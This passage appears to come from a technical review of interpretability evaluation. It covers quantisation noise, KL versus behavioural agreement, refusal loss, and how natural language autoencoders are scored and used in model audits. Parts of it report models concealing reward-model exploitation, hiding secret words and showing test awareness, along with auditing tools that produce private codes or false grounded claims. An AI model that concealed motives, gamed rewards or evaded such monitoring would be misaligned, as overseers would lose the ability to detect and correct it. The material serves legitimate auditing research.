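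Greedy decoding removes the random choice of tokens but not every source of noise. When Kaya repeated 100 replies with each of two original models, all were identical, so the changed labels had to come from the changed weights. Other software is less stable. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave two models the same 2,400 multiple-choice decisions under different conditions.

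| What changed | Decisions that changed, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Restart of the program llama.cpp | 0 |
| Restart of the program vLLM | 0 to 22 |
| Different program, batch size or low-level code | 6 to 16 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 21 to 51 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 84 to 139 |

The 4-bit effects are well above the noise. But one 8-bit copy changed 21 decisions, and restarting a 4-bit copy of the same model changed 20. An analyst who ran the original model once and the spliced model once, on different software, couldn't attribute an effect of that size to the reconstruction.

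Random errors of the same size provide a further baseline. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 10.3 points fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. Kaya then made six other versions, either shuffling the rounding errors among the weights or replacing them with Gaussian noise of equal size. Compliance changed by up to 7 points in either direction in these versions, but by only −1.1 points on average, so the size of the error alone didn't explain the 4-bit copy's drop. For an SAE, the corresponding test would splice in activations with random errors, ideally drawn from the directions in which real activations vary, as Lee and Heimersheim did. The test needs more than one random version, because a single one can change behaviour by several points.

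### How many prompts, and which ones

If the true rate of disagreement is r, the probability of seeing none in N independent prompts is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If no disagreements appear in 300 prompts, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1%, and if none appear in 3,000, it is about 0.1%. Three disagreements in 300 would raise the 1% bound to about 2.6%. Blagojevich and Sunderland give 0.15% for no changes in 2,400, slightly above the 0.12% from this formula, because their interval is two-sided. Even with a bound of 0.1%, a model that receives a million such requests could act differently on 1,000 of them.

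The effective number of prompts is often smaller than the number tested. Results from ten requests, each reworded 300 times, are weak evidence about an eleventh. If the conclusion concerns refusals, only the prompts that the original model refuses count. If it refuses 60 of 3,000 prompts and no disagreement is found, the reconstruction could still turn up to 5% of refusals into compliance.

Prompts must also come from the cases that the conclusion is about, because disagreement concentrates where the model's choice is close. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantisation as adding Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the margin m between two options. The probability that the choice changes is then

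P(change) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 50% for a tie, 16% for a margin of σ, and 2.3% for a margin of 2σ. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 89–100% of the changes occurred at margins below 2σ. The paper also tested three language models as judges of which of two answers is better. The shares of comparisons with such small margins were 33%, 55% and 90%, and quantisation changed 6.4%, 8.0% and 37.6% of the decisions. A set of clear-cut requests can therefore make a poor reconstruction look faithful.

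The style of a prompt can matter as much as its topic. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did, but it refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks 5.7 points more often (an exploratory result). Wording can even change which parts of a model perform a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested GPT-2 Small on choosing between singular and plural verbs in sentences built from various templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Agreement on one group is thus weak evidence of agreement on the other, even though a person would call both the same task.

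### When KL prefers the worse circuit

Researchers who search for circuits often choose between candidates by KL divergence, assuming that a closer output distribution means closer behaviour. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit with the lower divergence also agrees better with the model. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit could score better by keeping more of the model.

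Geng and colleagues tried replacing the signals from outside each circuit with signals from another prompt (called resampling), average signals, and zeros. They computed each circuit's KL from the full model on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured agreement, which is how often the circuit gave the full model's answer, including its mistakes. They always used resampling to measure agreement. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower KL also has the lower agreement.

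The study covered fourteen tasks. Four use language models with published circuits, including the earlier examples of completing a name and continuing a year. The year task counted any later year as correct instead of requiring the model's exact answer. The other ten tasks use small artificial models with known computations. In a first experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits by swapping components in and out of the known ones. Under resampling, KL misranked 4.4–7.8% of candidate pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the artificial ones. No search algorithm had produced these candidates, so the misrankings came from the scoring.

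They then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss of agreement in a misranked pair, in percentage points.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
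| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With zeros, KL did only slightly better than random choice, which would misrank about half of the pairs, leaving ties aside. Among the language-model tasks, the most extreme case was the hand-edited circuits for continuing a year. Switching from resampling to zeros raised misranking there from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit that KL preferred was worse by 25.5 points on average. Two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, did no better than KL overall. Under resampling, they misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the discovered pairs on the language-model tasks, compared with 18.0% for KL.

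Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion, in which the components inside a circuit still compute normally but receive inputs unlike those in the full model. A circuit can score well because it handles the replacement signals well, whether or not it reproduces the model's behaviour.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in agreement of at least half a point. They restored the full model's original signals at some of the replaced connections in both circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections, searching on one set of prompts and confirming on the other. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made KL rank the better circuit higher. In 60 pairs, this required restoring only about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the missing inputs of a single component.

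The replacement signals therefore contributed to these errors, but the experiment doesn't provide a way to fix them. The search requires knowing in advance which circuit is better, and the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute by itself.

The misranking rates under resampling should also be read cautiously. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt, and the average losses were only 0.9–2.0 points, so some of the reversals would probably disappear with a different sample. KL and agreement can also differ legitimately, as in the earlier case of a decision at even odds. An analyst whose conclusion is about probabilities could reasonably prefer the circuit with the lower KL.

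A more basic problem is that agreement was itself always measured with resampling, so the behavioural standard contains some context distortion too, and the comparison favours resampling over averages and zeros. The table therefore doesn't establish which replacement best shows what the circuit does inside the full model. Published circuits also didn't always agree closely with the model. The circuit for names agreed on 99% of prompts, but one for completing Python documentation agreed on only 34%.

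The problem should be milder for an SAE spliced in at one layer, because the other components stay in place and only their inputs change. Splicing in SAEs at many layers makes the situation more like that of an isolated circuit.

### Changes hidden by equal accuracy

Developers quantise models to save memory, and they used to check the copies mainly by accuracy. Dutta and colleagues showed how much this can miss by counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six quantisation methods changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points on seven benchmarks, yet all but one produced many flips, up to 13.6%. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

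*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the sum of the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model gave only six fewer right answers than the original over 31,275 questions, although 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

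Such a close balance seems unlikely, because a right answer can become wrong in several ways but a wrong one can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margins. Models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. 4-bit quantisation of Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on the MMLU benchmark and 5.0% of its right ones.

The same cancellation can occur with reconstructions. Papers that report only a spliced model's accuracy, or only its refusal rate, therefore don't give analysts enough information to judge conclusions about particular prompts.

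### Does KL predict flips and refusals?

Under narrow conditions, downstream KL is a good predictor of how many tokens change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measured both quantities in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When the error is small, the gap between the top two tokens moves in proportion to the error, while KL grows with the error's square. The number of changed tokens should therefore grow with the square root of KL, and in these models it roughly did. Cutting KL to a quarter only about halves the number of changed tokens, so an improvement reported in KL overstates the improvement in agreement.

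For copies of one model on one kind of text, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, the figure was 10.8%. Both figures exclude pairs with nearly equal flip rates. Most of the difference arises because KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.04, while in another text one token in ten has a KL of 0.4 and the rest have a KL of zero. Both texts have an average KL of 0.04, but the average square root is 0.2 in the first and 0.063 in the second, so the second should have only about a third as many flips.

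The total variation distance between next-token distributions avoids this problem. The median number of flips per unit of total variation was 1.05, and total variation misordered only 1.3% of the pairs across models and texts. An analyst who can run both models should count the flips, but total variation is more useful for comparing published results. All these measurements used teacher forcing, so they don't cover how differences grow in free generation.

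KL is much less informative about the direction of the changes. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 quantised copies of one model and 41 of another. Overall, copies with higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. In that group, KL still correlated with the number of results that changed (+0.94 and +0.55). KL is therefore useful for checking whether individual verdicts stay the same, since a change in either direction counts against the reconstruction. It is less useful for conclusions about a rate, such as how often the model refuses.

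Indirect measures can miss a loss of refusal behaviour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared text quality and safety across 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality score held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12–68 points. Internal checks didn't identify these cases either, because the direction associated with refusal had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original direction in every quantized copy tested, whether or not the copy still refused.

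Kadadekar didn't test KL, but Kaya measured something close to it, the drop in the likelihood of the original model's own replies. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop of the three models, 0.038 nats per token, but the largest change in compliance with jailbreaks. When Kaya halved the rounding error, the drop was only 0.005 nats, yet compliance still fell by 5.8 points. But Kaya measured those likelihoods on replies to harmless prompts. KL at the opening tokens of replies to the jailbreaks might have revealed the change in compliance. Until someone shows that it does, an analyst drawing conclusions about refusal should count refusals.

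### What agreement leaves out

Agreement does not measure how close a decision was. Suppose the original model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the spliced model 55% of the time. Under greedy decoding both always refuse, so they agree perfectly. Yet the KL at that token is 0.54 nats, and under random sampling the spliced model would comply nearly half the time. Sampling repeatedly, or reporting the margins with the agreement, would reveal the difference.

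To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the replacement model's errors back in as fixed corrections and hold the model's attention patterns constant, so every output matches the original exactly. They point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms, and compare this to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve near one point but can depart from it elsewhere. To look for differences, they change a feature and check whether the original model responds as the replacement predicts. The responses broadly matched, with some deviations. Comparing outputs on the unaltered prompt couldn't have revealed those deviations, because the corrections guarantee a match there.

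## Scoring explanations written in text

An auditor can quote a sentence from the text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates about an activation as a finding, and a safety conclusion may rest on that sentence alone. But the usual score, reconstruction error, is one number for several paragraphs of text.

### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads those paragraphs and outputs a vector. If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's output, training minimises

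E‖h − R(z)‖²

At first the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists the information a language model would need to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance.

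After the warm start, the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and descriptions with a smaller error earn a higher reward. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start, because the squared error doesn't require the text to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May 2026 that this stage raises explained variance to 60–80%. They scale every activation to length 1 before scoring, so tokens with enormous activations don't dominate the score.

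Reconstruction error serves as the score because nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare the explanations with. As explained variance rose during training, the descriptions improved on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test). Explained variance is less reliable for comparing models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had lower explained variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests.

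In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a baseline reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description. It explained 64% of the variance. The scores above come from a different model, so the comparison is loose, but an NLA could evidently get much of its score by quoting text that the auditor already has.

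### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Russian kept coming up in the NLA descriptions long before the model wrote any. The auditors then suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with replies still in the original language. After that, their conclusion no longer depended on the NLA.

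In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence an output, supported this interpretation.

It is harder to confirm that a model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed this awareness, so the percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled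 and are useful mainly for comparison. The percentages moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed activations towards or away from awareness.

A lack of such descriptions is only weak evidence that the model lacks awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA's descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

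The most controlled evidence comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. One flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The auditor, an AI agent, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the target's training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual quirks but not the motive. NLAs also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all of the target's training data. They gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the relevant documents almost at once.

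This NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the motive. The verbaliser may state a fact that is true of the model on every prompt without reading it from the activation. Success in the game therefore does not by itself show that the description reflects what was in the activation, though this hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead.

### What the score lets through

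The reconstructor produces one vector from the whole description, so the score penalises the verbaliser for a false sentence only if the sentence moves that vector away from the original activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often this happens with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test compares two descriptions and selects the one whose reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

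The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the correct description, such as "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance, and leave 96–98% of the words alone. The original won only 60.2% of comparisons against these altered versions, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

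Changing one word to make a claim false adds little to the reconstruction's error because the change moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and the new word moves it by about 1.6 degrees. If the two were exactly at right angles, the total error would be only 22.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as a false claim.

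The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor detects falsehoods, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true. If the conversation had nothing to do with trademarks, both claims being compared would be false, and no judge could do better than chance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the reconstructor by deleting claims from the explanations. Deleting true claims increased reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But the results were too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. The verbaliser was right about themes more often than about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a real chronicle that the passage never mentioned, a mistake much like the sharp but wrong digits in some compressed images. The rate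 of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's auditors read for recurring themes.

### Flipping one claim at a time

In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited 1,517 specific claims made by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit uses a normalised reconstruction score:

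r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, and c₀ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test a claim, Dingeto replaces it with a false alternative, leaves everything else unchanged, and recomputes the score. The claim is "grounded" if the score falls by more than a set threshold.

The descriptions scored 0.84, but only 4.2% of their specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score to 0.75, and hiding all their content words lowered it to 0.04. These results would make sense if many of the words indicate the same general subject, so that changing one has little effect on the reconstruction but removing them all ruins it.

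Dingeto stresses that 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds too weakly for the flip test to detect every grounded claim. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, still a small minority.

The score doesn't support an ungrounded claim, but the claim may still be true. In this NLA, many details were probably not available to the verbaliser. Linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts with only about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. A verbaliser that has learned to write specific sentences will fill in missing details with plausible ones.

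### Private codes

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on artificial stories, where the correct description of every activation is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. From an activation before the juggling, the NLA produced a description that scored 0.94 but had Mia at the market, carrying a mirror, then painting and finding a shell.

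| Word in the description | Correct word | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends most on the word "paint", which is wrong and describes an event the model hadn't yet read about. The verbaliser and reconstructor had come to use the word as a signal for something else, a practice Dingeto calls a private code. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, and the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

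To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. For the facts affected by codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

It is unclear how common such codes are in full-sized NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and explained variance fell only slightly. In Denamganaï's test, having another model rewrite a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different activation would. Both results are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a faithful paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still places her at a market, so a paraphrase test would not detect the kind of code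 in the table, and replacing the reconstructor is a better test.

There are other reasons for caution. In some early training runs at Anthropic that skipped the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as explained variance rose. On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, Dingeto found that 48% of the words an NLA stated were grounded but only 6% were true.

Dingeto addresses this by training the target model itself, with extra predictors that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. With this training, the codes disappeared in the artificial stories, and the share of true words rose to 44–46% on Pythia-160M. The method protects only the chosen facts. It also requires further training of the model, so it doesn't help someone auditing a finished one.

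### Better reconstruction, worse explanations

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether more training keeps making descriptions from NLAs for Qwen3-8B more useful, as it would if explained variance tracked usefulness. Some of their tests resemble an auditor's questions. In one, the descriptions are used to determine whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and in others, to find facts about a text's author that the model has trouble reporting itself. They also tested whether descriptions revealed a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, a concept inserted into the activations, or a plausible method for a maths problem that the model answered without written working.

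Every score rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the scores for maths methods and for the historical period of a text had peaked and fallen. Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, which fit the results of different tests.

| Possible explanation | Tests that fit it | What happened after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The activation doesn't contain the information | Influence of a hint; author's age | Little change, even with better NLAs |
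| The activation contains it, but reporting it earns too little reward | Maths methods; historical period | Scores fell as reconstruction improved |
| Reporting it earns reward, but the NLA hasn't learned to do so yet | Secret words; inserted concepts | Scores kept rising for most of training |

The reward-based explanation is the most worrying for someone who selects an NLA by explained variance. A description has limited space, so a detail that helps reconstruction a little can displace one that would help an auditor a lot. Minimizing plain squared error had the same effect in the earlier three-component example, where all 3 bits went to the two larger components. However, Bazzani and Mossing haven't directly shown that this displacement caused the falling scores.

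The standard NLA reads one activation from one layer. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead made it better at revealing inserted concepts and some secret words. Adding a learned summary of earlier positions improved its answers about historical period. A final 50 training steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made descriptions substantially more accurate but reduced sensitivity to inserted concepts. Together, these changes improved most scores, but not those for hints or the author's age.

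The effect of the factual reward depended on when the researchers applied it. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. Dingeto had a related failure when trying to train a verbaliser to make grounded claims. The training score improved because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no gain.

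Another change, multiscale training, reduces the compute needed to cover long transcripts by training the NLA to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because the clue was concentrated at the start of the reply. It helped expose invented facts until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Auditors therefore have to choose the window size based on how widely the relevant information is spread.

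### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the criterion itself. They imagine a description which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to find the right activation. The part about softening bad news explains what the state does, but the verbaliser could delete it, or write instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little or no effect on the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld call the first part identifying and the second characterising, and argue that reconstruction supports only the identifying part.

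Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This suggests that a word about the model's view of its situation corresponded to something that affected its choice.

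Šekrst and Geld accept the causal effect but not the description of the altered state as a belief. The state could also be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and either would respond in the same way. They add that the evidence came from changing the model's activation, not from the reconstruction score. They make a similar point about awareness of being tested, since a state that only tracks artificial-looking prompts would also differ between tests and ordinary use. The deletion experiment removed only claims about the input text, so it didn't test the characterising parts.

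Their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to those parts goes too far, since they grant that such words can change the reconstruction. If two activations differ only in what the model intends, stating the intention helps the reconstructor tell them apart. But the reward for stating it depends on how much the activations differ, which may be very little. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a statement about the model's purpose, even though training gives the verbaliser some incentive to get it right.

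Anthropic advises treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works least well in the most important cases, because nobody has ground truth for a production model's hidden aims. They propose reporting the identifying and characterising parts of a description separately, and marking a characterising claim as unverified until it has passed a test. One test is to edit the claim, reconstruct from both versions and steer the model with the difference, as in the experiment with even numbers. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

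A failed steering test wouldn't refute the claim, though. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half the time.

### Comparing the description with the transcript

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether NLAs do this. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

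For many such experiments, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points counted as having an effect, and those that changed it by at most 15 counted as having none. In some runs, Opus 4.8 could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations).

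None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and searching for better prompts and settings didn't change it. The tools did affect individual predictions. In the example above, the NLA's description referred to a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor, but other descriptions misled it or missed what mattered. A judge model found that the NLA's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both.

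The release audits differ from this test in ways that could favour NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of their cases were simple, such as coding mistakes, while auditors investigate more elaborate behaviour and often ask what a model believed. But a claim about belief often implies a prediction. If an auditor reports that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought that was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive.

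NLAs can still reveal information missing from the audited model's own answers. For almost every wording of the question that Bazzani and Mossing tried, Qwen3-8B identified an author's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. Using a stronger model to read the text may therefore make the NLA unnecessary when auditing a small model, but an auditor of the most capable model available may have no stronger model to use.

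### Checking a single claim

An auditor who wants to rely on a particular sentence can run four checks:

- **Flip the claim.** Replace it with a plausible false alternative and measure the change in reconstruction. The edit must alter nothing else. Only 68% of the edits by one model that Dingeto tried met this condition, and the oversized ones inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. If the description repeats the claim, change every occurrence. In Dingeto's audit, 95% of edits that carried no signal moved the score by less than 0.017, so smaller drops mean little.
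- **Swap in an independent reconstructor.** Train it without the verbaliser's descriptions, then flip the claim again. If the score no longer falls, the claim may have worked only as a private code.
- **Probe for the claim.** Train a probe on labelled activations and compare its answer with the description. Dingeto did this in the artificial stories and flagged a claim when a probe contradicted it with over 90% confidence. All 27 flagged claims were false, but the test missed 706 other false claims, mostly because the probes could not read the relevant facts with enough confidence. A lack of contradiction is therefore not confirmation.
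- **Compare with the transcript alone.** Give the same reader the transcript without the NLA and ask the same question. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in the reports published with new models omit this comparison. If the reader reaches the same conclusion, the NLA may corroborate it but did not reveal it. The auditor should list separately any claims that appear only in the NLA's descriptions, since those are the ones that most need an independent test.

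## Testing which measure predicts that a conclusion survives

Each distortion measure discussed so far misleads in some cases. To find out which one misleads least often for a given kind of conclusion, analysts can test the measures on models for which they already know the right answer, then use the best one on models for which they don't.

### The procedure

1. Collect conclusions whose truth the analyst already knows for the original model. Useful sources are models that researchers have trained to have a hidden trait, such as the secret words and the concealed reward-seeking in the previous section. Include comparable models without the trait.
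2. Build many reconstructions at the same rate. For SAEs, this means the same layer, dictionary size and number of active features, but different designs, training losses and random seeds.
3. Apply the same fixed procedure to every reconstruction and record whether the conclusion survives. Whoever gives the verdicts should not know which models have the trait.
4. Compute each candidate measure on separate prompts.
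5. Pair every reconstruction on which the conclusion survived with every one on which it failed, and count how often the measure gives the survivor the lower distortion:

score = (pairs in which the survivor has the lower distortion) / (number of survivors × number of failures)

Ties count as half. A useless measure scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. This is the AUROC used earlier for probes, computed over reconstructions instead of prompts.

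The known trait takes the place of a conclusion about the original model, because nobody can read a raw activation the way they read an NLA's description.

The collection needs models with the trait and models without it. A reconstruction that has lost all information about a model's internals still supports the conclusion "no hidden motive", so if no model in the collection had one, the conclusion would survive even the worst reconstructions. A procedure that always reports a hidden motive would look perfect if every model had one.

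Matching the rate also keeps a measure from looking predictive just because it partly reflects the number of active features. An SAE with 500 active features will usually have lower FVU and KL than one with 20, and more conclusions will probably survive on it, so almost any measure looks predictive in a collection that mixes the two. For the same reason, the analyst should compare only reconstructions that bear on the same conclusion, then average the scores over conclusions.

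Training a model on thousands of examples of one quirk may make that quirk easier to find than a trait that arose by accident. A measure that works for trained traits could still fail for natural ones, so the collection should include some weak traits and some facts about ordinary models that researchers have confirmed by other means.

### An invented example

Suppose an analyst has six reconstructions of a model with a known hidden trait. All the numbers here are invented.

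| Reconstruction | Conclusion | FVU | Downstream KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Survives | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | Survives | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | Survives | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| D | Fails | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| E | Fails | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| F | Fails | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the three survivors with each of the three failures gives nine pairs. FVU places A and C ahead of F only, and B ahead of E and F, so it orders 4 pairs correctly and scores 0.44. KL places A ahead of all three failures, and B and C ahead of E and F, so it orders 7 pairs correctly and scores 0.78.

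These results don't establish that KL is the better measure. If KL had no relation to survival, every set of three reconstructions would be equally likely to be the survivors. KL would score at least 7 out of 9 on 4 of the 20 possible sets, so it would do this well by chance 20% of the time. Even a perfect score would occur by chance 5% of the time. Changing one verdict can also reverse the result. If the conclusion had failed on A, FVU would have ordered 5 of 8 pairs correctly and KL only 4.

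With 20 survivors and 20 failures, a useless measure would score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of experiments, so a score of 0.78 would be unlikely to arise by chance. This assumes that the 40 reconstructions are independent. Twenty training runs of one SAE design provide a lot of evidence about that design but little about others. An analyst who tries 20 useless measures should expect about one of them to pass a 5% test, so the best-scoring measure should be tested again on new conclusions.

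Errors in the verdicts limit how high any measure can score. If 10% of the verdicts in each group are wrong at random, even a perfect measure scores only about 0.90. The analyst should therefore repeat the survival test on some reconstructions to see how often its verdict changes.

### When the measure repeats the outcome

A measure can score well simply because it is almost the same as survival. Suppose the conclusion is "the model refuses requests for help with weapons", and it survives if the spliced model refuses the same 200 requests as the original. Behavioural agreement on those 200 requests would then score perfectly without predicting anything.

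If the measure is computed on different requests, it no longer shares chance errors with the conclusion, but the two still share a definition. Agreement on 200 other weapons requests would therefore still predict the conclusion well. This is fine if the analyst can count refusals on the next model too, since a direct test is better than a substitute. But it doesn't show which measure works for conclusions that the analyst can't test directly, which are the ones that need a substitute. The tests of NLAs during training were more informative, because recovering a secret word is a different task from rebuilding an activation. Likewise, the most informative result for the decoder-preserving SAEs was their performance on the name task, which their training loss didn't include.

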